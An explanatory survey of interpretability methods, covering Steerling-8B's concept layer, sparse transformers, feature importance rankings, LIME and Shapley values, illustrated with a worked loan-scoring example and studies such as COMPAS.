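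*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that developers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, since no list of concepts covers everything a large model knows. That makes sense if the goal is accuracy, but leakage can also hide the reason for a decision. If a bank's "steady job" score also encoded the applicant's postcode, the bank could give "no steady job" as its reason for refusing a loan when the postcode had led to the refusal.

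### Prototypes and what counts as similar

The prototype networks that Rudin proposes for images use examples in place of concepts. They compare image patches using lists of numbers computed deep inside the network, so two patches with similar numbers may not look alike to a person. Even when they look alike, the reader can't tell whether the match depends on colour, shape or something else. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021), Hoffmann and colleagues misled such a network with small changes to its images, including the traces left by ordinary JPEG compression.

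### Steerling-8B: a concept layer in a language model

No short list of concepts could cover everything people write about, so Steerling-8B combines a very long list with two channels for whatever the list misses. The company Guide Labs released the model, which has about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), in February 2026. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain how they built it.

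A system called Atlas produced the list of concepts. Atlas split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a language model tagged each passage with its topics, purpose and tone, producing about 14 million different tags. Atlas then grouped tags with similar meanings, threw out incoherent groups, named the rest and merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 concepts. Most are topics, and a few describe tone or mentions of demographic groups. The team then trained a smaller model to label the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages.

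The concept layer sits near the end of the model. Like most language models, Steerling-8B has a transformer, a stack of attention and other layers that turns the text into a list of numbers, h, for each position. An ordinary language model converts h directly into a score for every token it might produce. Steerling-8B first estimates how strongly each concept is present, from 0 to 1. Each concept also has its own list of numbers, and the model multiplies this list by the concept's strength. It can then write h as a sum:

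h = known concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

The known concepts come from Atlas. The discovered concepts, about 101,000 of them, are ones the model learned without labels. The remainder is whatever is left of h after subtracting both. A token's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so it splits in the same way:

score of token y = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

Here kᵢ is the strength of known concept i, and Kᵢ is its list of numbers. Similarly, uⱼ and Uⱼ are the strength and list for discovered concept j, ε is the remainder, and W_y is the list of weights for token y. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products.

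In an invented example, the token "court" has a score of 6. The known concept "criminal trials" has a strength of 0.8, and Kᵢ · W_y is 5, so the concept contributes 4 points. Discovered concepts add 1.5 and the remainder adds 0.5. If someone sets the strength of "criminal trials" to 0 and changes nothing else, the score falls to exactly 2. How much less likely "court" becomes depends on the scores of the other tokens. To keep explanations manageable, the finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts for each token.

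Training the known concepts is awkward because the labels show which concepts occur in a passage but not where. The model therefore combines its strengths across the passage into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

For three tokens with strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Training pushes the result towards 1 if the passage has the label and towards 0 if it does not. Two other losses push the discovered concepts to capture what the known ones miss without duplicating them. To limit leakage, the team also replaced the model's own concept strengths with the true labels, all the time at first, then about half the time, and not at all by the end of the last stage before instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests.

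Steerling-8B learns to fill in randomly hidden, or masked, tokens instead of predicting the next token, and it writes by filling in blocks of 64 tokens. Its training includes so many masks that it learns to treat a mask as missing information. Someone can therefore mask a word in the prompt to test how much it affected the output, without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. Ordinary language models usually have no such mask, which complicates prompt attribution for them.

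### What the concept layer costs

Madsen and colleagues measured how much the concept layer worsened prediction by training small models with and without it on the same data. Some models predicted the next token and others filled in masked tokens. In the next-token models, ten times as much computation reduced the prediction loss by about 13% without the layer and 15% with it. In the masked models, the reductions were about 11% and 15%. The performance penalty from the concept layer therefore did not grow with scale in these tests.

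The improvement is steeper because the list of concepts is the same length whatever the size of the model, which puts small models at a disadvantage that shrinks as models grow. The list accounts for about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model, 4% in Steerling-8B, and under 1% at the size of the largest current models. The steeper improvement is therefore not a sign that concepts make models learn better.

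The computation that Madsen and colleagues list for the small models varies by a factor of only about 50, although they describe these tests as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times the largest of these amounts. The fitted curve predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. This supports the forecast, but training a second 8-billion-parameter model without the concept layer would test more directly how much the layer worsens performance at that size.

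They also compared Steerling-8B with other open models of about the same size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The table gives average benchmark scores in per cent, and its two columns use different sets of benchmarks.

| Model | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
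| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues say the base model performs within about 10% of its peers' average. Based on the scores in the table, it is 11% below that average, and 26% below after instruction tuning. The gap also varies by test. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the base model scored 46.4, while four of the six peers scored between 63 and 66.

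Much of this gap may be unrelated to concepts. The peers had more computation and different training data, and the team later identified mistakes in its own training. For example, it hid too many tokens late in training, and the model's MMLU score fell by about a quarter from its peak before a further round of training restored it. The small paired models are better evidence about the layer itself, which appears to reduce performance modestly.

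### How much of Steerling-8B a person can read

Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), calls the model the first inherently interpretable language model. Unlike a short decision tree, it can be read only in part. A reader can see that the concept "criminal trials" added 4 points to the score for "court", but not why the transformer assigned that concept to the passage. The billions of parameters that compute the concepts are as hard to read as those of any other language model.

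The exact split also doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful. The remainder is by definition whatever the concepts leave over, so the three parts would add up to h even if every concept were meaningless. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design that left out the remainder and passed only the two concept parts to the output. That forces all information through the concept layer, but Madsen and colleagues compared the options and kept the remainder because removing it reduced capability too much.

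The value of these explanations therefore depends on how much of each score comes from the concepts and whether their names are accurate. Concepts supply 87.6% of the total size of the contributions in the base model and 89.3% after instruction tuning. Guide Labs also reports that deleting the remainder from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But the percentages for concepts combine known and discovered ones, so they don't measure how much of a score comes from concepts named before training.

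People name the discovered concepts only afterwards, by looking at which tokens each one makes more likely. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists some that are easy to recognise, such as British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. On the company's own measure of coherence, which runs from 0 to 1, discovered concepts mostly score between 0.20 and 0.30 and known ones between 0.35 and 0.45, though the two groups overlap considerably.

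The accuracy of the names is harder to establish. A concept's strength is trained to match the labels, but it could also encode something else. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. The number of points attributed to "sports" would be correct, but the name would mislead the reader about what those points represent.

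Several of the developers' measurements bear on this question, but none settles it. The model detects known concepts in new text with an AUC of 96.2%, which shows that it reproduces the labels, but those labels come from another model. Human annotators saw the words most closely associated with each of 100 concepts, and found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases and an incoherent one in 17%. In blind ratings of 34 concepts, they preferred Atlas's names to names written by other people, by 3.98 to 3.50 out of 5. These ratings are good evidence that the names suit the text Atlas collected, but they did not test what Steerling-8B's concept strengths encode.

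A more direct check is to examine which tokens each concept promotes inside the model. A language model acting as judge rated how well those tokens matched the concept's name, with an average score of 3.77 out of 5. The main training did not directly require this match, so it is some evidence that the names describe what the concepts do.

Another test is to turn a concept up artificially and see whether the text changes as expected. Turning up "criminal trials", for example, should move the text towards that subject. After the main training run, the developers tried this with 72 random concepts and had a language model score the results from 0 to 2. Turning up a concept made it more prominent in the text than asking for it in the prompt did (1.07 compared with 0.91), but the writing was much worse (0.97 compared with 1.59). Some rarer concepts never became active, however strongly the developers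 turned them up. The developers then trained the model specifically to respond to these changes, which raised prominence to 1.25 and quality to 1.06. Because of this extra training, the improved scores are weaker evidence of whether the original concepts already worked as named.

Madsen and colleagues answer the charge of overclaiming with a narrower definition. They call a model inherently interpretable if it meets five conditions:

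1. The concepts are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. The explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone changes a concept or hides an input.
3. Training has prepared the model for such changes.
4. The names describe what the concepts encode.
5. The concepts account for a stated share of the output, and the model reports the rest.

They say that this does not make the whole model understandable. For the final scoring step, the first two conditions hold by design, which a separate explanation method usually cannot offer. The fourth is a matter of degree. The overlap between known and discovered concepts, where lower is better, rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction tuning, which made it harder to tell which kind of concept was responsible for an output.

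### Other designs and the size of frontier models

Concept bottleneck large language models (CB-LLMs), which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2025, use a similar combination on a smaller scale. Their concepts are specific to particular tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or sorting news into world, sport, business and technology. A second, unlabelled channel carries what the concepts miss, as Gao, Meng and colleagues explain in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026). To keep the concepts out of that channel, the developers use adversarial training, in which one part of the system is trained to detect the concepts there and the rest is trained to prevent their detection. Gao and colleagues classify such hybrids as readable by design but note that they give up some faithfulness in return for capability. The same trade-off applies to Steerling-8B's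 remainder.

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, published in November 2025, were designed to be readable where models with concept layers are not. The researchers forced nearly all of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others. For a simple task, they could then remove everything the model did not need and read what was left. One small circuit chooses whether to close quoted text in computer code with a single or double quotation mark. An early layer detects the opening mark and its type, and a later attention step copies that information to the end of the text. The circuit shows how the model computes its answer, whereas Steerling-8B's split shows only which concepts contributed to it.

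The researchers estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Their clearest explanations also concern narrow tasks. A legal argument or a medical diagnosis would presumably involve far larger circuits, which a person might not be able to follow even if every connection were visible.

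Both kinds of model are small by current standards. Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish their sizes, but Kimi K2, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 100 times as many as Steerling-8B. Training Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 130 times as many. Madsen and colleagues argue from their scaling curves that a readable frontier model is feasible. If those curves hold, the concept layer would add little to the cost of such a model, but the transformer beneath it would be larger and no easier to read.

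## Ranking features by their importance to a whole model

A feature importance ranking orders features by how much a model relies on them over a whole dataset. Developers can produce one even for a model that nobody can read, by measuring how much its accuracy depends on each feature. An auditor might use a ranking to check whether a bank's model depends on applicants' postcodes, and a scientist might use one to decide which measurements are worth taking. The common methods can rank the same features in very different orders, often because they measure different things.

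### Shuffling one feature

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, works with any trained model. The developer measures the model's average error on a dataset with known outcomes, then shuffles one feature's values among the people in the dataset and measures the error again.

importance of feature j = average error with j shuffled − average error on the original data

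Shuffling a feature's values preserves their overall spread but breaks their link with the outcome. The shuffle is random, so *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for these methods, recommends repeating it several times to get a stable score.

If the target is the loan model's own score and the error is the squared difference, the original error is 0. Shuffling J (steady job) changes its value for half the applicants, which moves their scores by 20 points if they have high debt and 50 if they have low debt. The squares, 400 and 2,500, average 1,450, and since only half the applicants are affected, the importance of J is 725. The same calculation gives 425 for D (low debt) and 0 for S (savings), because the formula doesn't use S. An auditor can see from these numbers what this particular model relies on.

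### Training again without the feature

Drop-and-refit importance, also called leave-one-covariate-out or LOCO, deletes a feature's column, trains a new model on the remaining features and records how much the error rises. It tests whether a model can predict as well without the feature.

Without J, a new loan model can use S instead and make no errors, so J has an importance of 0. S also has an importance of 0. Without D, the best a new model can do is predict 45 for everyone without a steady job, which is off by 5 points, and 80 for everyone with one, which is off by 20. The squared errors are 25 and 400, and their average, 212.5, is the importance of D.

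J therefore ranks first by permutation and ties for last by drop-and-refit. Both rankings are correct, because the bank's formula relies heavily on J but a new model could use S instead. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici point out in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) that drop-and-refit compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much either one relies on the feature.

Two scores of 0 also don't mean that a developer can delete both features. Deleting both J and S would raise the error to 362.5. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) recommends removing or shuffling features in pairs and retraining, since single-feature scores cannot reveal this overlap.

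The two methods disagree on real data too. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, trained a random forest to predict daily bicycle rentals from 12 features. Both methods ranked temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the data among the top six, but in different orders. In similar hourly data, Hooker and Mentch found that temperature ranked high when they only shuffled its values, but low when they also retrained the forest, probably because season and month provide much of the same information.

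### Adding up the splits in trees

Random forests and other tree ensembles have a measure of their own, impurity importance. Impurity is how mixed the outcomes are among the cases that reach a question in a tree. For numerical outcomes it is usually the variance, and for yes/no outcomes it is often 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of yes. Each question reduces the impurity, and the feature it uses gets the credit:

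importance of feature j = sum, over all questions about j, of (share of cases reaching the question) × (impurity before − average impurity after)

The loan scores have a variance of 518.75. A tree that splits on J first reduces this to 212.5, so J is credited with the reduction of 306.25. Splits on D then remove the remaining 212.5. But splitting on S first would have worked just as well, and then S would have received the 306.25 and J nothing. In a forest, chance determines how the trees divide this credit between J and S.

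The measure takes almost no extra computation, because the program calculates the reductions anyway while it grows the trees. However, it favours features with many possible values. A yes/no feature can split the cases in only one way, while an income column with 1,000 different values can split them in 999 ways, and one of those splits may look useful by chance. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, warned that random forest rankings are unreliable when features differ in scale or number of categories, as they often do in genetics. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, developed a corrected version that removes the bias caused by the number of categories and is almost as fast as the original.

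### Sharing credit among overlapping features

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, proposed SAGE, which asks how much of a model's predictive power each feature contributes. It starts with no features, when the best the model can do is give everyone its average prediction. It then reveals the features one at a time and records how much the error falls with each. The order matters, so SAGE averages over every possible order, following the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain:

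importance of feature j = average, over all orders, of (error just before revealing j − error just after)

For the loan model, predicting 62.5 for everyone gives an error of 518.75. Revealing J reduces the error by 306.25 if J comes first, by 362.5 if only D is already known, and by nothing if S is already known. J comes first in two of the six possible orders, after D but before S in one, and after S in three, so its score, the average reduction, is (2 × 306.25 + 362.5)/6 = 162.5. S also scores 162.5 and D scores 193.75, so the three scores add up to the original error of 518.75.

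S gets credit even though the model never uses it, because this version of SAGE measures which features carry information about the outcome. It fills in an applicant's hidden features from the known ones, and someone with savings always has a steady job. That requires knowing how the hidden features depend on the known ones in every combination, and *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) notes that exact calculation is intractable. In practice, programs usually fill in hidden features with values from random people, which reduces S's score to 0 in the loan example. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the scores reflect the model's mechanism more and the information in each feature less.

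| Method | J | D | S | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 725 | 425 | 0 | What does this model rely on? |
| Drop-and-refit | 0 | 212.5 | 0 | What would any good model need? |
| Impurity, asking about J first | 306.25 | 212.5 | 0 | Which questions reduced the variance in this tree? |
| SAGE, realistic fill-ins | 162.5 | 193.75 | 162.5 | What carries information about the outcome? |
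| SAGE, random fill-ins | 334.4 | 184.4 | 0 | How much does each feature add to this model's accuracy? |

Covert and colleagues tested SAGE on five datasets by training models on thousands of different sets of features and checking whether sets with a higher total importance gave better models. On images of handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.487 for SAGE, 0.486 for permutation importance and −0.454 for drop-and-refit. Deleting one pixel makes almost no difference to a retrained model, so drop-and-refit scores for pixels are mostly noise. SAGE's correlation was never more than 0.003 above that of permutation importance, and on credit data it was slightly lower.

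A feature with a high SAGE score may not be worth keeping. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites cases where choosing features by their Shapley scores gives a poor set. In the loan example, J and S have equal scores, but a developer who keeps one gains nothing by also keeping the other.

### Replacing a feature that cannot simply be removed

A model trained on three features needs a value for each. To test the model without one of them, a developer has to substitute another value, and the result depends on the substitute. Shuffling J gives half the applicants a combination that has never occurred, either a steady job with no savings or savings with no steady job. In a more extreme example from Hooker and Mentch, shuffling pregnancy status in a dataset that includes sex tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

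The loan formula ignores S, so the impossible applicants don't distort its importance scores. But suppose another version adds 100 points for a steady job and subtracts 100 for savings. Every past applicant would get the same score, because the two terms cancel. Shuffling S would now raise the error by 5,000, and the importance of J would rise from 725 to 9,225. Both increases come from how the model scores applicants unlike any the bank has seen.

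Ewald and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases with two nearly identical features, x₁ and x₂, that had nothing to do with the outcome. A linear model with extra terms for pairs of features learned to include 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, which is close to 0 for every case in the original data. Shuffling either feature stopped the two terms from cancelling and made that feature look important.

A model's predictions for unrealistic cases are also likely to be poor, because its training data contained no examples like them. Hooker and Mentch simulated outcomes as a weighted sum of ten features. The first five each had a weight of 1, and the ninth had a weight of 1.2. When all the features were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling ranked both above the other three features with a weight of 1, and often above the ninth, in random forests and neural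 networks.

Hooker and Mentch traced the problem to regions with almost no training data. Because the correlation was so high, almost no case combined a high x₁ with a low x₂, but shuffling produced many that did. A tree bases its predictions for these on the nearest training cases, which may have both features low or both high. Its prediction can therefore change a lot even when the shuffled feature is irrelevant. Neural networks also gave unstable predictions in these regions. Plain linear models kept the correct ranking because a feature's effect in them is the same everywhere.

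Adding interactions removes that protection. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) trained a linear model with pairwise interactions on house values in Boston. Shuffling a measure of residential zoning raised the squared error by about 220, although predicting the average value everywhere would have given an error of about 84. When they restricted the shuffling to realistic combinations of feature values, the increase fell to 0.72, and property tax and access to highways became the most important features. Their random forest was much less affected, so the size of the problem depends on the model as well as the data.

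### Keeping the replacements realistic

*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) proposed conditional permutation, which shuffles a feature only among cases that are similar in other respects. Another way is to predict the feature from all the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and add them back to the predictions. For example, if a house is predicted to have six rooms but has seven, the extra room may be added to another house's predicted number, but a cottage will not be given twelve rooms.

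Conditional shuffling avoids many impossible cases, but it also changes what importance measures. In the loan data, S determines J, so conditional shuffling leaves J unchanged and its importance is 0. That would mislead an auditor who wanted to know whether the bank's formula uses J. D keeps its importance of 425 because it is independent of the other features. The features now rank in the same order as under drop-and-refit, but D's importance is twice as high. Shuffling D gives half the applicants the wrong score, while a model retrained without D always predicts the midpoint, which halves the average squared error.

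The same thing happens in the ten-feature simulation, where Borgonovo and colleagues calculated that when x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, the conditional importance of each falls from 0.167 to 0.033, while other features with the same weight stay at about 0.176. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) treats this as a serious underestimate. That is correct if the goal is to measure how strongly each feature affects the outcome, but not if it is to measure what a feature adds once the others are available. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, offer a setting that adjusts the measure between these two goals.

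The alternatives also take more work. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) notes that drop-and-refit requires retraining the model once for each feature, while conditional shuffling requires an extra model to predict each feature from the others, although a simple one may be enough. When there are many features, few cases are similar in every respect, so even conditional shuffling may produce unrealistic cases. Borgonovo and colleagues can guarantee realistic replacements only if the features depend on each other in a particular mathematical form. Their two restricted methods also gave the Boston zoning measure very different scores, 0.72 and 54.

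### Showing the shape of an effect

A partial dependence plot shows whether a feature raises or lowers the output and whether its effect levels off, which a ranking doesn't show. The plot is made by setting the feature to the same value for everyone, averaging the model's predictions, and repeating for other values. In the loan model, the average is 45 if nobody has a steady job and 80 if everyone does. A steady job adds 20 points for some applicants and 50 for others, so the average rise of 35 doesn't match the effect for any actual applicant. An individual conditional expectation plot shows this difference by drawing a separate line for each applicant.

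Partial dependence can also rely on impossible cases. A plot for age would include predictions for 20-year-olds with 30 years of work experience. Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid most of these by changing each case only slightly. To plot the effect of age, the program might take the people aged 40 to 42, calculate how much the prediction changes between 40 and 42 for each of them, and average the changes. It does this for every age band and adds up the averages:

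ALE at age x = sum, over all bands up to x, of the average change in prediction across the band

### Importance across all good models

Because equally accurate models can rely on different features, Fisher and colleagues propose model class reliance, which is the range of a feature's importance across a whole Rashomon set of models with close to the best accuracy. They measure one model's reliance on a feature as a ratio:

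reliance = error with the feature shuffled / original error

A model reliance of 1 means that shuffling the feature leaves the error unchanged, and 2 means that shuffling doubles it. Model class reliance gives the lowest and highest values among the good models in a class. If the lowest is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the feature. If the highest is near 1, a developer can drop the feature with little loss of accuracy.

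The loan formula has zero error, and the ratio would divide by it, so the example uses the difference instead. Every version of the formula that replaces J with S, or with a weighted average of the two, gives past applicants the same scores. Across these versions, reliance on J ranges from 0 to 725, as does reliance on S, but reliance on D is always 425. An accurate model has to use debt, while its use of jobs or savings depends on which version the bank chose.

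Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial score whose formula is secret. Using data on 3,373 defendants from Broward County, they looked for models that predicted COMPAS scores for violent reoffending. Among models whose error was at most about 10% higher than a reference model's, reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. Reliance on age, prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. A model can therefore imitate COMPAS fairly well without using race or sex, but not without the other three features.

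This fits Rudin's reply to ProPublica that COMPAS might not use race, but doesn't prove it, because the range also includes models that rely modestly on race and sex. The conclusion applies to COMPAS only if at least one of the models relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, and outsiders can't check that without its formula.

*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) extended this idea by recording how much each good model relies on every feature, which can show that models relying less on one feature rely more on another. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) found that importance measures calculated across a Rashomon set can be unstable when the data change slightly.

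### Importance and causation

All of these methods change the data given to a model and observe what happens to its error, without changing anything in the world. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, and the records do not include how sick each patient was. A model that predicts deaths will rely on whether a patient received the drug, because patients who received it died more often. The drug may rank near the top even if it has no effect or saves some of the people who take it.

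Fisher and colleagues show that a causal reading is justified for a yes/no treatment under three conditions. The model must predict the true average outcome for every kind of patient. Each kind of patient must have some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it. Among patients with the same recorded features, who gets treated must be unrelated to how they would fare with or without treatment. The drug example fails this last condition.

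Even when all three hold, the score does not measure the treatment's average effect. A drug that helps half the patients and harms the other half by the same amount has an average effect of zero but can still be important to the model. The score also depends on how many people receive the drug. If nearly everyone receives it, shuffling the drug's column changes few values, so a drug that saves many lives can rank near the bottom.

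## Dividing one prediction among its features: LIME and Shapley values

Unlike an importance ranking, LIME and SHAP can explain a single applicant's score. They give each feature a share of that score, which they find by feeding the model altered versions of the input and measuring how the output changes.

The applicant with a steady job, low debt and savings scores 100 and gets the loan. The number of those points a method credits to the job depends on how it splits the 30-point bonus. It also depends on who the applicant is compared with, since a steady job gives no advantage over other people who have one.

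### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

A complicated model may behave almost like a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single case. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), relies on this. It works in five steps:

1. Describe the input as parts that can be present or absent, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photo.
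2. Make thousands of altered copies with random parts switched off, by deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the model on each copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the weighted results.

The weights of that linear model are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

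L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the black box, x is the original input and z is an altered copy. The list z′ uses 1s and 0s to show which parts are present in the copy. The weight πₓ(z) is exp(−distance(x, z)²/σ²), so a small σ puts most of the weight on copies very close to x. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In practice it limits explanations to a chosen maximum number of features, which the program picks with the lasso, a kind of regression that shrinks the weights of weak features to zero.

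For the successful applicant, switching J and D on and off gives the four scores 40, 60, 50 and 100. Switching S off changes nothing, so savings get a weight of 0. If all four cases count equally, the result is the linear formula from the section on readable models, with 35 points for the job and 25 for low debt. Now suppose each feature switched off halves a case's weight, so that the four cases count ¼, ½, ½ and 1. The fit changes to

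score = 26.7 + 40J + 30D

and the job is now worth 40 points and low debt 30. More generally, if each feature switched off multiplies the weight by w, the job gets 20 + 30/(1 + w) and low debt gets 10 + 30/(1 + w). As w approaches 0, these rise to 50 and 40, which is what the applicant would lose by losing the job alone or the low debt alone. They add up to 90, although losing both would cost only 60.

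The value of w sets how large a neighbourhood the explanation covers. Whoever runs LIME has to choose it, because nothing in the loan model determines w.

### What LIME helped people notice

To test whether LIME's explanations reveal a bad model, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained one on 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. They then showed the students the same photos with the patches that LIME had picked out.

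Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample was small, and there was no comparison group that looked at the photos twice without explanations. LIME was also well suited to revealing this flaw, because snow fills a patch that LIME can switch off. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME could not explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photos "retro" in this way, because the tone is in every patch.

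Another of their experiments used a classifier with a flaw that nobody had planted. It sorted online discussion posts into Christianity and atheism, and was right 94% of the time on its test data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A version trained without many such words scored lower on the same test data, at 88.6%, but it was right on 69.0% of newly collected web pages, compared with 57.3% for the original. People recruited online, who had no expertise in machine learning, were good at picking the better classifier from the explanations, whereas choosing by test accuracy would have led them to the worse one.

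Because LIME uses random copies, two runs can explain the same prediction differently. In the loan example, the linear model misses every score by some amount. If it happens to underestimate most of the random copies with savings, the fit will assign savings a few points. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise because distant copies count for little, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that LIME's explanations have sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Using more copies reduces the sampling noise but doesn't determine how large the neighbourhood should be.

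### Shapley values

Shapley values replace the choice of weights with a set of conditions that a fair division should meet. SAGE uses them to divide a model's accuracy among its features, and the same rule can divide one prediction. Write v(T) for the model's output when only the features in a set T are known, and n for the number of features. Feature i then gets

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! × (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T with i added) − v(T) ]

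The sum covers every set T that leaves out feature i, and |T| is the number of features in T. The first bracket is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in T come before i. The second bracket is what i adds to T. So φᵢ is the average of what i adds to the features before it, taken over all orders, as in SAGE.

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 that this is the only rule with four properties, which Nadel and Wettenstein list in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025):

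- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the difference between v with all features known and v with none.
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every set get equal shares.
- **Null player:** a feature that adds nothing to any set gets 0.
- **Linearity:** if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

Efficiency, also called local accuracy, keeps the shares on the scale of the prediction, which makes them easier to read (*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, 2025).

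The successful applicant scores 100, and someone with no job, high debt and no savings scores 40, so there are 60 points to divide. If we add the job first, the score rises from 40 to 60, and low debt then raises it to 100, so the job adds 20 points and low debt adds 40. If we add low debt first, the score rises from 40 to 50, and the job then raises it to 100, so low debt adds 10 points and the job adds 50. On average, the job adds 35 points and low debt adds 25, while savings add nothing in any order.

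Equal-weight LIME gave the same numbers only because the bonus involved just two features. If a 30-point bonus required three features, Shapley values would give each of them 10 points, while the equal-weight fit would give each 7.5 and leave a quarter of the bonus unassigned.

### Whom to compare with, and how to fill the gaps

The four properties determine how to divide a total once v is fixed, but not which v to use. As with SAGE, v depends on how the program fills in the missing features.

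Explanations often use the average applicant as the baseline, which here means a score of 62.5 and leaves 37.5 points to divide. Researchers call it the interventional or marginal rule when the missing features come from random people:

v(T) = average of f(known features as they are, other features from random people)

The average score is 80 when only the steady job is known, 75 when only low debt is known, and 100 when both are known. The job adds 17.5 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes after low debt, so its share is the average, 21.25. Low debt gets 16.25 and savings get 0. The shares for the job and low debt equal their terms in the additive model from the section on readable models, 17.5 and 12.5, plus half of the 7.5-point pair term each.

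The conditional or observational rule fills in the missing features from people who match the applicant on the known ones:

v(T) = average of f over people who share the known features

Because S always equals J, knowing S alone now raises the average score to 80, just as knowing J does. Whichever of the two comes second adds nothing. Averaging over the six possible orders gives the job 10, savings 10 and low debt 17.5.

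| Compared with | Missing features | J | D | S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with nothing (40) | set to "no" | 35 | 25 | 0 | 60 |
| Average applicant (62.5) | from random people | 21.25 | 16.25 | 0 | 37.5 |
| Average applicant (62.5) | from matching people | 10 | 17.5 | 10 | 37.5 |

The last two rows explain the same score from the same model against the same baseline, but they rank J and D in opposite orders, and only the last row gives a share to a feature the model never uses. The shares in that row also depend on which features the bank stores. If it stored one more feature that always equals J, J's share would fall from 10 to about 6.5. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two rules agree only when all the features are independent of each other.

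None of these numbers shows how the score would change if the applicant's circumstances changed. The applicant with low debt and no steady job scores 50. The interventional rule attributes −21.25 points to the missing job and +8.75 to the low debt, relative to the average applicant. Finding steady work would raise the score by 50 points, but the explanation doesn't include that figure.

### True to the model or true to the data

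In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right rule depends on the purpose. Interventional values are true to the model because they credit only the features it uses, while conditional values reflect how features vary together in the world, which makes them true to the data. The original SHAP paper defined its values by the conditional rule but approximated them with the interventional rule.

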